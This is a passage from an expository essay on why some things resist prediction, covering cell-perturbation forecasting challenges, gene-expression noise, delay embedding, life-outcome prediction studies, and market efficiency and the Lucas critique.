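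Other teams have reported similar results. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three established models across ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also beat leading deep learning methods with a simple baseline in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer comparisons in which foundation models do better on some measures, and considers the question open.

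### Two years of the Virtual Cell Challenge

A more recent test is the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition run by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. Teams predict the results of experiments that the institute has carried out but not yet published, so their models cannot have seen those results during training.

The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge used about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells and 300 gene knockdowns. Teams received some of the results and predicted others in the same kind of cell. More than 300 teams made final submissions. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, models did not yet consistently outperform naive baselines on every measure, and almost all did worse than the baseline on average error across all genes. The scoring did not penalise results below that baseline, so the leading teams concentrated on the other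 two measures, telling the effects of different knockdowns apart and identifying which genes change, and made real progress on both. The winning team combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data.

The 2026 task was harder. Teams had to predict the effects of knockdowns in six cell lines for which they had no perturbation results (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). For each line, they received only measurements of undisturbed cells and a list of 300 genes, though they could train on any other data they could find. Three lines were used for a live leaderboard and the other three for the final test.

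The score averages six measures. On each, predicting the average response to all the knockdowns scores 0, and using one half of the real cells to predict the other half would score 1. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* that the median score on the validation leaderboard was 0.071, and that 540 of the 1,458 teams scored below zero. In the final test, the three best teams scored 0.4399, 0.3348 and 0.3263.

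The best models now clearly predict better than the average response does, even in unfamiliar cells, but they are still far less accurate than a repeat of the experiment. The 2025 and 2026 scores can't be compared because both the task and the measures changed. The winner, from the gene-sequencing company Illumina, scored 0.83 on matching each predicted response to the correct knockdown but 0.06 on naming exactly which genes would change significantly.

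The leading teams made these gains by reusing data from earlier interventions. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, reports that the top five teams started from real knockdowns in other cells and adjusted them for the new ones. They could do this because public data from two other cell lines already covered 298 of the 300 test genes. Illumina had its own very large collection of these experiments. The runners-up, two independent researchers, assembled 222 public datasets from 86 cell types and conditions. The third team used a foundation model, but combined its output with existing experiments and corrected the result statistically.

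Wang and colleagues' own entry shows how much a forecast can gain from data on related cell lines. AI agents, directed by a few people, improved the entry over 34 days. An early version averaged the responses that other researchers had measured in related cell lines. It scored 0.1081 on the validation leaderboard, which would have beaten more than half the final field. Giving more weight to similar cell lines and enlarging the predicted effects raised the score to 0.1323. The largest single gain came from combining separate models of the size and direction of each response, which raised it to 0.1787. The final entry scored 0.2342 on the leaderboard and 0.2199 in the final test. Larger neural networks did not replace this method, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the networks were compared from the start with a method the agents had spent weeks tuning.

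Borrowed responses work less well where cells differ. According to DeepTech深科技, Arc found that the ten best models on the validation leaderboard predicted responses to a given knockdown that were too similar across cell lines, with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 compared with an actual 0.55. They also predicted too many changes. A typical knockdown significantly altered 22 to 44 genes in the validation cells, whereas Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. In the final test, the models did worst on a brain tumour cell line where knockdowns had unusually wide effects. David Burke, a member of Arc's AI advisory committee, concluded that current models add little to a direct measurement in another cell line.

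Prediction is therefore hardest for the responses specific to a new kind of cell, where the teams had no causal data. Undisturbed cells must contain some clues to those responses, and better models may extract more of them. Nobody knows how much more, because no one has shown which features of the response can be identified from the data the teams received.

RNA data is also incomplete, because it does not show how much of each protein is present, where the proteins are or how the cell has chemically modified them. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, by Turbine, a company that competed in 2025, describes RNA data as "only a fingerprint" of a cell's internal state. A hidden common cause could be among the things RNA data leaves out.

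### Identical genes, different cells

Most of the challenge score depends on averages over hundreds of cells. Predicting one cell is harder, because cells with the same genes in the same dish still differ.

Michael Elowitz, Arnold Levine, Eric Siggia and Peter Swain separated two reasons for this in *Stochastic Gene Expression in a Single Cell* (2002). They added two genes to the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, one for a cyan fluorescent protein and one for a yellow one. Both genes had the same control sequence and sat at matching positions on the bacterium's circular chromosome, so anything that affected the whole cell, such as a shortage of the machinery that reads genes, should affect both colours alike. A difference between the colours within one cell had to come from chance events at the individual genes.

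The brightness of each colour in each cell then gives two quantities. Write c for cyan and y for yellow, scaled to have the same average, and use angle brackets for an average over all cells:

intrinsic noise² = ⟨(c − y)²⟩ / (2⟨c⟩⟨y⟩)

extrinsic noise² = (⟨cy⟩ − ⟨c⟩⟨y⟩) / (⟨c⟩⟨y⟩)

Intrinsic noise measures how much the two colours differ within cells, and extrinsic noise measures how much they rise and fall together from cell to cell. If four cells had cyan and yellow readings of (6, 8), (8, 6), (12, 14) and (14, 12), both colours would average 10. The readings within each cell differ by 2, so the squared intrinsic noise is 2²/(2 × 10 × 10), or 0.02. The product of the two readings averages 108, so the squared extrinsic noise is (108 − 10 × 10)/(10 × 10), or 0.08. Their sum, 0.10, is the variance of either colour divided by the square of its mean, and a fifth of it is intrinsic.

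In the real bacteria, both kinds of noise were substantial. Some cells were noticeably more cyan and others more yellow, although nothing in their genes or surroundings made either colour more likely. Intrinsic noise fell when the researchers made the genes more active.

Single cells are hard to predict because the numbers of molecules involved are small. A cell may have only one or two copies of a gene and a handful of RNA molecules made from it, and each molecule appears or breaks down at an irregular moment. In the simplest model of such events, a count that averages n varies by about √n. A count that averages 4 therefore varies by about 2, or 50%, while a count that averages 10,000 varies by about 100, or 1%. Averages over many cells are predictable because these variations mostly cancel out, as they do in the share of heads in many coin flips.

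Extrinsic noise is also a hidden common cause. Across a population of these bacteria, the cyan and yellow readings rise and fall together because both genes are in the same cell, much as X and Y share a regulator in model B. Someone who saw only the readings might think that one gene controls the other.

Intrinsic noise may not be strictly random, since an observer who could track every molecule might foresee some of the collisions that start or stop a gene. Nobody can do that in a living cell, so forecasters can only give probabilities. Better causal data would improve those probabilities, but would not let forecasters predict which of two identical genes will produce more protein in the next hour.

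### What the history of one variable can reveal

An observer can sometimes predict a system despite hidden variables, because under certain conditions the past values of one measured variable contain all the information that measuring the others would provide.

Consider an invented island with rabbits and foxes, where an observer counts only the rabbits. Each year the populations follow these rules:

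rabbits next year = 2 × rabbits − foxes

foxes next year = ½ × foxes + rabbits/10

Suppose an observer who can count only rabbits finds 100 in the first year and 170 in the second. Without foxes there would have been 200, so the observer can infer that there were 30 foxes in the first year. The second rule then gives 25 foxes in the second year, and the first rule gives 315 rabbits in the third.

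The foxes can even disappear from the calculation. Combining the two rules gives

rabbits in year 3 = 2.5 × rabbits in year 2 − 1.1 × rabbits in year 1,

which again comes to 315. Someone who had never heard of foxes could find the numbers 2.5 and 1.1 from a few years of rabbit counts.

The mathematician Floris Takens proved a general version of this in *Detecting Strange Attractors in Turbulence* (1981). Suppose that m numbers describe the full state of a system, that the state stays within bounds, and that it changes by a fixed, smooth, deterministic rule that can also run backwards. Then for almost any such rule and almost any smooth measured quantity s, the list of 2m + 1 successive values

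(s(t), s(t − 1), …, s(t − 2m))

matches the full state one to one. Two different states never produce the same list, so the list fixes the future as completely as the state does. The technique of replacing unmeasured variables with past values of a measured one is known as delay embedding. For a system with two variables, the theorem guarantees that five values are enough, though two were enough on the island.

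The ecologists George Sugihara and Robert May tried the idea on real populations in *Nonlinear forecasting as a way of distinguishing chaos from measurement error in time series* (1990). One of their examples used monthly counts of measles cases in New York City from 1928 to 1963. An epidemic depends heavily on how many children have not yet had the disease, which the case counts do not directly show. But a large outbreak reduces that number and a period with few cases lets it grow, so the recent history of cases carries information about it.

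To forecast measles cases, Sugihara and May took the latest few months of counts, found the most similar stretches in the first half of the record, and averaged what had followed them. They then compared the forecasts with the second half. A few decades of records were enough because far fewer variables matter for measles than for the weather, where the same kind of search is impractical. The forecasts were good a month ahead and got worse further ahead, which Sugihara and May took as a sign of chaos. For chickenpox, accuracy did not fall in this way, and they concluded that the counts were mostly a yearly cycle plus random noise. If so, the detailed history improves a forecast only slightly once the time of year is known.

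The measles record also ends in 1963, the year the United States licensed its first measles vaccine. Vaccination makes children immune without producing any cases, so the old link between past counts and future epidemics no longer holds.

The same thing happens on the island if someone removes all 25 foxes in the second year. The rabbits then double to 340, but the formula based on their history still predicts 315. An observer who does not already know the rules cannot even work out the number of foxes from the rabbit counts, because twice as many foxes eating half as much each would produce the same counts. Delay embedding can therefore forecast an undisturbed system without helping to predict the effects of an intervention.

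Even the first part is difficult in cells. The usual methods of reading a cell's RNA destroy the cell, so Perturb-seq can measure each cell only once. Researchers can use fluorescent proteins to follow a few genes in a living cell over time, but a very large number of variables may matter. The theorem also requires a deterministic rule, and the noise that Elowitz and colleagues measured violates that requirement.

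### Alive, but unpredictable for other reasons

Unlike a coin or a storm, a cell is alive under the working definition, since it maintains its own chemistry and belongs to a population that evolves. But these forecasts fail because researchers lack causal data and because small numbers of molecules behave irregularly, not because the cell is alive. Both problems also occur in nonliving systems. If two lamps always come on together, someone watching them cannot tell whether one gets its power through the other or both depend on a switch in the next room. A few molecules reacting in a test tube would also fluctuate.

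The cyan and yellow genes in Elowitz's bacteria were there for the researchers' purposes and did nothing useful for the cells, yet their output still varied. Evolution helps to explain why a cell has so many interacting parts to measure, and some organisms benefit from behaving randomly, but neither fact accounts for this noise.

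## Life outcomes: weak forecasts from thousands of survey answers

In 2017, 160 teams of researchers competed to predict how American 15-year-olds and their families were doing, using information the families had provided by the time the child was nine. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that no team predicted the outcomes accurately. The task was in one respect easier than predicting the effect of a gene knockout, because the teams only had to find which answers tend to go with which outcomes, without working out which variables cause which.

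### The Fragile Families Challenge

The competition, called the Fragile Families Challenge, used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, gave vocabulary and reading tests, and noted the condition of the home. The data from birth to age 9 contained 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. About 73% of the entries were blank, partly because some families missed interviews and many questions applied only to certain people.

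The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's average school grade
- the child's "grit", or self-reported perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship it had faced, such as hunger or unpaid bills
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job through a layoff
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

The organisers released these outcomes for half of the families so that the teams could train their models, and held back the rest for scoring. A model with thousands of variables can memorise the families it is trained on. Some entries fitted the training families almost perfectly but did little better than guesswork on the others.

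The score, R², compares a model with someone who guesses the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (model's total squared error) / (total squared error from guessing the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for guessing the average, so an R² of 0.19 means the model's squared error is 19% smaller than the error from guessing the average. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the best scores as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. Scores for the other three outcomes were no higher than 0.06, according to the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025). On the four-point grade scale, guessing the average missed by about 0.65 points (the square root of the average squared error), and the best model missed by about 0.59.

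Salganik and colleagues also tested a simple model with only four variables, chosen by an expert. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, marital status and education. The fourth was the outcome itself, or a closely related measure, when the child was 9. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others.

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual results. The teams also tended to predict poorly for the same families, mostly those with unusual results, such as very high or very low grades.

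A model with a low R² can still be informative, especially about rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy*, which reanalyses the Challenge, notes that only 6% of the training families had been evicted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all families have a 9% risk of eviction and the other half 3%. A model that gave every family's exact risk would still have an R² of only about 0.016. A housing charity might find the threefold difference in risk useful, but the model could not identify which families would be evicted.

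### Error from missing information and error from learning

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide prediction error into two parts. Write X for everything the survey measured about a child, Y for the child's outcome and f(X) for the prediction. Then, on average over children and training samples,

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

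prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Two children could have identical data on all 12,942 variables but grade averages of 2.0 and 3.6. A model would have to make the same prediction for both. The best prediction, 2.8, is off by 0.8 for each child, so the irreducible error is 0.64 when squared. A model trained on too few families might predict 3.0 instead, which raises the average squared error to 0.68. The additional 0.04 is learning error.

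To find out where the error came from, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. The researcher leading each interview did not know the child's grades.

Some children's lives had changed after the last survey the models could use. Bella had a stable early childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Charles went to school online, and the model predicted a grade average of 3.15. He reported 1.75, because in the term being measured he was doing his schoolwork in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered.

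The survey missed other relevant facts that already existed. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities for a time, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents gave her an address that qualified her for a better school. Lola averaged 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. For Hennessey, the survey covered the right subject too coarsely. A question about how close she felt to her mother had four possible answers, and she chose the lowest, "not very close". In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The model had predicted 2.71 for her, but she reported 1.25.

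These stories are plausible, but they don't prove what caused the grades. People can usually explain a surprising result afterwards, and some children lose a parent without falling behind at school. The interviews also don't show how much each kind of gap adds to the total error.

Learning error arises because there are many more possible combinations of answers than families to learn from. Even if every variable were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2^12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and considered only their separate and pairwise effects, there would still be 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 training families.

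Data on more families would therefore reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the model would have more to learn from the same number of families.

"Irreducible" can mislead, because this error is fixed only for a given set of variables. A question about helpful neighbours might have reduced it. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) criticise the usual division into reducible and irreducible error, partly because researchers can eliminate some kinds of error faster than others. According to a summary by the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science in Oxford, they also argue more broadly that nobody can know whether further improvement is possible in an open and changing system. The Challenge scores apply to one set of data and methods and do not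 establish a permanent limit.

### Has the ceiling moved?

Predictive accuracy for the same families has hardly changed. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, extended the test from 6 outcomes to 484 and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average. On the five outcomes also used in the Challenge, the models scored close to the 2017 winners. The selected model's R² was typically only 0.01 higher than that of a model with a single variable.

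A few outcomes were much easier to predict. R² reached 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes tend to persist or change steadily, so complicated models add little. The child's sex and height ranking at age 9 were enough to predict height as well as the best model did.

Much larger datasets exist in countries that keep population registers, which are linked government records of births, jobs, incomes, addresses and family ties. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of PreFer, a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained models on the records of about 4 million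 people. Others used a detailed survey, where outcomes were known for only 987 of the people available for training.

PreFer scored the models by F1, which combines both the share of new parents that a model identifies and the share of its predicted new parents who have a child. A perfect score is 1.

| Basis of the prediction | F1, survey | F1, registers |
|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
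| Stated intention to have a child | 0.64 | Not recorded |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated upper limit | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of those it predicted would have a child did. Predictions from the small survey were at least as good as those from the much larger registers. Part of the survey's lead arose because births were more common among its respondents, but it still scored 0.63 after Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this. Its main advantage was a question about whether people wanted a child. More register records would not have made up for the lack of this question, since the register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 training cases.

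The upper limits in the table come from a simulation by Sivak and colleagues of people whose age, relationship and intentions were fully known, and who always acted on those intentions. Only how quickly they conceived, whether a pregnancy led to a birth, and whether contraception failed were random. The table gives ranges because the limit is lower when contraceptive failures cause more of the births. Better biological knowledge might make some of this randomness predictable, but real lives also contain chance events that the simulation leaves out. The best models fall well short of the limit, so they probably also lack useful information.

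Modern AI methods did not improve the forecasts in PreFer. One team trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on sequences of life events. Another adapted a large language model to life histories written as text. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of an older method that combines many decision trees.

However, the PreFer teams built their models in 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model with 24 billion adjustable numbers to life histories from surveys, so that knowledge from its earlier training could compensate for small samples. This could reduce learning error, but it could not supply the information that Bella's father was about to die.

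New kinds of data may help more. Essays, for example, can contain details that no questionnaire covers. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* applied language models to essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The models predicted cognition and education about as well as genomics or expert assessment, or better.

In September 2026, another team gave six recent language models the profiles of 93,901 survey respondents and had them guess each person's satisfaction with life. According to *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure* (2026), the guesses largely kept the differences between social groups but varied much less than the real answers. The models guessed people's present satisfaction, so the study did not test forecasting.

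These results do not show whether the newest AI can predict individual lives accurately. Cantrell and colleagues used only standard methods, and they consider it an open question how well newer ones would perform on their data.

### Do people defy prediction because they choose freely?

These studies give little sign that outcomes people choose are harder to predict than outcomes that happen to them, which we would expect if free choice were the main reason the forecasts failed. Having a child is often a choice, yet in PreFer people's stated intentions alone predicted births far better than basic demographic facts did. Few people choose when they die, but the best model in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* predicted individual lifespans with an R² of only 0.013. N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?* explains that average lifespans differ by roughly three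 years between social groups, while ages at death within any one group are spread over more than 25 years. In the Challenge, layoffs, which employers decide, had the lowest score of all the outcomes.

These comparisons are rough because the studies used different data, periods and measures. Still, the interviews point to causes of error that have nothing to do with the child's will. Bella's father died, and the survey gave Hennessey four answers to choose from. Charles chose to play video games, but he did so while working in the basement, and his grades recovered when his mother intervened.

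The data cannot rule out a role for choice. Irreducible error measures how much outcomes differ among people with the same recorded answers, whatever the reason. *Unequal Luck* proposes treating unexplained variation in education as an indirect sign of luck, but someone who believes in free choice could treat it as a sign of choice. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to measure the chance events or the choices themselves. Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues (2026), in *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course*, describe unexpected life events as a likely cause of the unpredictability, and draw on studies that estimate the effects of random events directly.

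Accurate forecasts would not rule out choice either. When someone says they plan to have a child and then has one, they have acted towards an outcome, as the working definition of agency requires, and their plan made the birth easier to predict. Whether such a choice is free is a philosophical question that can't be settled by measuring forecast accuracy.

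## Markets: prices that respond to forecasts

A forecast of a share price can change the price, whereas a weather forecast doesn't divert a storm. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge could not affect the families either, because the outcomes they were predicting had already happened. If traders believe that a share (a part-ownership of a company) is about to become more valuable, they buy it, and their buying raises the price straight away. Foreseeable changes therefore tend to happen early, and most of the remaining changes are ones nobody foresaw.

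### A share worth $110 tomorrow

Suppose a share trades at $100 and everyone learns that it will be worth $110 tomorrow. Anyone who buys at $100 can make $10 overnight, so no owner wants to sell at that price. Buyers offer more until the price reaches about $110 today, or slightly less to allow for a day's interest. A forecast of $110 for tomorrow is still right, but a forecast that the price will rise overnight is now wrong because the rise has already happened. From then on, only unforeseen news will move the price.

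Traders seldom know a future value exactly. If they think a share will be worth either $120 or $100 tomorrow, with equal probability, and they don't mind the risk, they will pay $110, the average of the two. The price will then move by $10, but nobody can predict the direction.

The economist Paul Samuelson turned this reasoning into a theorem in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. Write P(t) for today's price and I(t) for everything traders know today. If competition drives today's price to the average that traders expect for tomorrow, then

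P(t) = E[P(t+1) | I(t)], and so E[P(t+1) − P(t) | I(t)] = 0.

The expected price change is zero whatever the traders know. They know the past prices, so a week of rises gives them no reason to expect a gain or a loss the next day. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Samuelson also extended the result to prices that grow at a steady average rate.

The company behind a share can still be quite predictable, as LeRoy (1990) explains in *Capital Market Efficiency*. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $11 a share next year and $24.20 the year after, then close, and investors require a return of 10% a year. The share is worth 11/1.1 + 24.20/1.1², or $30, today. A year later, with one payment left, it is worth 24.20/1.1, or $22. An investor who paid $30 now has $11 in cash and a $22 share, a gain of 10%, and will gain another 10% in the second year. The payment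 more than doubles, but because investors expected this, the return is the same in both years. The return would change only if a payment were larger or smaller than expected.

### What the argument assumes, and what it leaves open

Real markets meet the theorem's conditions only approximately. Most investors accept risk only in exchange for a higher average return. If the reward they demand changes over time, returns become partly predictable even though nobody has made a mistake. Sims (1980) therefore points out in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices* that competitive prices need not be martingales in general, though they come close over short intervals. From one day to the next, interest and the reward for risk are both close to zero.

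Traders must also be able to bet against a share as easily as they can buy it. They bet against it by borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Miller (1979), in *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory*, noted that the standard argument assumes such bets are as easy as buying. If they are difficult, a price that optimists have pushed too high may stay there until events disappoint them.

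Economists call a market efficient if its prices already reflect the available information, an idea that Eugene Fama reviewed in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970). LeRoy describes Fama's three versions, in which the available information is past returns alone, all public information, or public and inside information together. Here too, unpredictability depends on the observer, because an executive who has seen bad results before they are published can predict a fall in the share price that the public can't. A market may therefore be efficient in the second sense but not in the third.

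Market efficiency is hard to test because a researcher can't show that a return was suspiciously high without a theory of how much return investors should expect for the risk. If the data don't fit, the market could be inefficient or the theory could be wrong.

Unpredictable daily price changes also do not show that prices are correct. Suppose a share costs $120 but is worth $100, and the gap closes evenly over five years. With about 250 trading days a year, the price falls by 1.6 cents a day. If the price also moves by a dollar or so on an ordinary day for other reasons, the decline will be hard to detect in daily changes.

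The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013) reports that stock prices are next to impossible to predict in the short run, but that the overall market is quite predictable over a few years. Weather forecasts, by contrast, are good for tomorrow and poor for next month. Stock prices tend to fall after they have been high relative to company earnings, and to rise after they have been low. Economists disagree about whether this long-run pattern comes from investors' mistakes or from changes in the reward they demand for risk.

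Some price movements are hard to justify even in hindsight. On 19 October 1987, US shares lost about 22% of their value, roughly half a trillion dollars, although LeRoy found no economic news from that day that was even mildly unusual. Hong Kong shares fell by a similar proportion in June 1989, but that fall had a clear cause, the Chinese government's recent suppression of the student protests. Economists have also tested whether share prices vary more than payments to shareholders can explain. The early tests had statistical flaws that exaggerated the excess variation. Later tests without those flaws still found excess variation, though perhaps less of it, and LeRoy concedes that the evidence is not conclusive.

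### The size of a price change is easier to predict

Samuelson's theorem limits forecasts of the average price change but not of how large a change will be. It shows that successive changes are uncorrelated, but Samuelson adds that they may not be completely independent.

Suppose a small drug company will announce the result of a trial tomorrow, and its share will be worth $150 if the drug works and $50 if it doesn't, with equal probability. The share trades at $100 today. Traders can predict that the price will move by $50, but not in which direction. Competition removes a foreseeable rise, but it doesn't remove this move, because knowing its size doesn't tell anyone whether to buy or sell. Traders can buy options, which are contracts that gain value from large movements, and the expected move will make those more expensive, but the share will still move by $50.

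Ordinary shares behave in a similar but less extreme way. Large rises and falls tend to cluster, and calm days tend to follow calm days. After the 1987 crash, for example, prices partly recovered within days. Forecasters can therefore predict volatility, the typical size of price movements, much better than they can predict direction. Robert Engle shared the 2003 Nobel prize in economics for a way to model volatility that changes over time.

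### Somebody has to look for the information

LeRoy begins with a joke about two economists. One sees what looks like a $100 bill on the pavement, and the other says not to bother checking, because someone would already have picked up a real one. The second economist's reasoning works only if some people do check.

Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), made this objection precise. If prices reflected everything research could discover, nobody would pay for research. But without research, prices would reflect none of it, and a single well-informed trader could profit. Neither situation can last as long as information costs something.

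In their model, a share pays θ + ε. Traders can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Informed traders buy more when θ is high, which raises the price, and the other traders try to infer θ from the price. They can't do this perfectly, because the price also depends on how many shares are on offer, which they don't observe. Traders switch between the two groups until information is worth exactly what it costs. If some traders remain in each group, then

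1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² measures how much the price reveals about θ, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Traders' risk aversion is a, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If n is 1 and the cost of research, c, makes e^(2ac) equal to 1.1, then ρ² is 0.90. Doubling the cost lowers ρ² to 0.79, and ρ² approaches 1 only as the cost falls to zero.

In the model, more random variation in the supply of shares does not change ρ², which measures how informative prices are. The variation makes prices harder to interpret, but this makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it until prices are as informative as before. Grossman and Stiglitz call the outcome an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Some predictability has to remain, because the profit from it pays for the research.

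### Patterns that weaken after publication

When researchers publish a pattern in share prices, other people can easily learn about it and trade on it, so the profit from it should shrink. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested this with 97 characteristics that 80 studies had linked to later returns, such as a company's size or its share's recent performance. For most characteristics, they calculated the profit from buying the 20% of shares with the best predicted returns and betting against the 20% with the worst.

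| Period | Average return per month |
|---|---|
| Covered by the original study | 0.582% |
| Between the end of the study's data and publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

Allowing for differences between the characteristics, McLean and Pontiff put the decline at 26% before publication and 58% after it.

A pattern can fade even if nobody trades on it, because researchers who try enough variables will find some that fitted past returns by chance, and these stop working on new data. McLean and Pontiff estimate that such statistical problems account for at most the first 26 percentage points of the decline, and attribute the remaining 32 to traders who learned from the publications. Other evidence supports the role of traders. After publication, people traded the shares involved more and placed relatively more bets against those with poor predicted returns. Post-publication returns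 were also lower where the shares were easier and less risky to trade.

Publication was not a controlled experiment, so something else could have changed at the same time, although the decline remained after adjustments for general trends. The decline is also an average, and McLean and Pontiff cite an earlier finding that momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well, grew stronger after a well-known 1993 paper about it. The typical pattern weakened but did not disappear, as one would expect if trading on it still involves costs and risks.

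Another problem with testing AI models on past share returns is that their training data may include the results. A language model trained on text from 2025 could produce an accurate "forecast" for 2023 from memory. Researchers can hide dates and company names, but the model may still recognise the events. A safer test uses only returns from after the training data end, much as the Virtual Cell Challenge used unpublished experiments.

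For a new model, such a test covers only a short period. Suppose a trading strategy earns 0.5% a month on average, with monthly returns that typically vary by 3% around that figure. Its average return would take about 12 years to reach two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Strategies with steadier profits need less time. But if many traders adopted the same successful model, their trades would probably erode its advantage, as trading seems to have done with published patterns.

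### When a new policy changes behaviour

Governments also use economic forecasts, and people adjust to what governments do. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a model can forecast the economy well and still give no useful information about the effects of a new policy.

Robert Lucas criticised economic models that used relationships estimated from past data, such as how much people spend out of extra income. Economists assumed that these relationships would stay the same under a different policy. Lucas objected that they arise from people's decisions, which depend on what people expect, including what they expect the government to do.

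Spending is one of Lucas's examples. Suppose people spend 90% of any income they expect to last and save any temporary gain. In past data, the extra spending that goes with each extra dollar of income will then average

0.9 × (variance of lasting income) / (variance of lasting income + variance of temporary income).

If three quarters of the variation was temporary, this comes to about 23 cents per dollar. A government that used the figure to plan a permanent tax cut of $100 billion a year would expect people to spend about $23 billion more, but people who knew the cut was permanent would spend about $90 billion more. The estimate was accurate for the period it came from, and people's preferences did not change.

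Lucas mainly criticized the idea that a government could lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Prices and wages had tended to rise faster in booms, and economists had built this into the leading models as a lasting trade-off. But if people come to expect the inflation, they can allow for it when they set wages and prices, and the old relationship need not hold.

This is a problem of partial data, because records from one policy don't show how people would respond to another, much as measurements of undisturbed cells may not reveal the effect of knocking out a gene. Even an experiment can mislead when its subjects are people, because their behavior, unlike a gene's activity, can depend on what they know about the experimenter's plans. A household that knows a tax cut is a one-year trial may respond differently from one that expects the cut to last.

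Lucas did not deny that the models were good at short-term forecasting. Forecasters kept them accurate partly by correcting the equations after recent errors, and people usually adapt slowly enough for this to work. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists need data from a range of policies, or a model of how people form expectations and make decisions. Such a model can also be wrong, so economists may still fail to predict the effect.

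### Is a market an agent?

A market consists largely of agents, since traders pursue goals and adjust when circumstances change, but this does not make the market as a whole an agent. Some groups, such as companies, have a better claim to be agents. A company's board can adopt a goal, direct employees to pursue it and change the plan if it fails. A stock market has no comparable way to choose a goal.

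Prices adjust to news because traders each want a profit, and none of them has to care whether the price is accurate. People can still learn from prices information they did not collect themselves. Someone using the loosest definition of agency, which includes thermostats, might count a market as an agent because its prices adjust to news and convey information.

Erratic prices are not evidence that a market has a purpose of its own. In Samuelson's argument, prices become erratic because traders predictably buy a $110 share whenever anyone offers it for less. The better traders foresee the future, the less pattern remains in the price changes. We would therefore expect erratic prices whether or not the market had a purpose.

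People still describe markets as if they had aims, and the choice of words can affect their forecasts. In *Metaphors and the market*, Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006) showed students how the Nasdaq index had moved on each of six days, along with a commentator's description. Some descriptions used agent metaphors, which present the price as acting by itself, as in "climbed higher". Others compared the price to an object pushed by outside forces, or used no metaphor. The students then predicted the next day's closing level on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher).

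When the commentary used agent metaphors, students who saw the prices as a graph made predictions that were 1.51 points higher after rising days than after falling days. The gap was only 0.55 points with object metaphors and 0.42 with none. Agent language therefore made these students expect the trend to continue, although one day's trend is almost no help in predicting the next. Among students who saw the same prices in a table, the metaphors had no clear effect.

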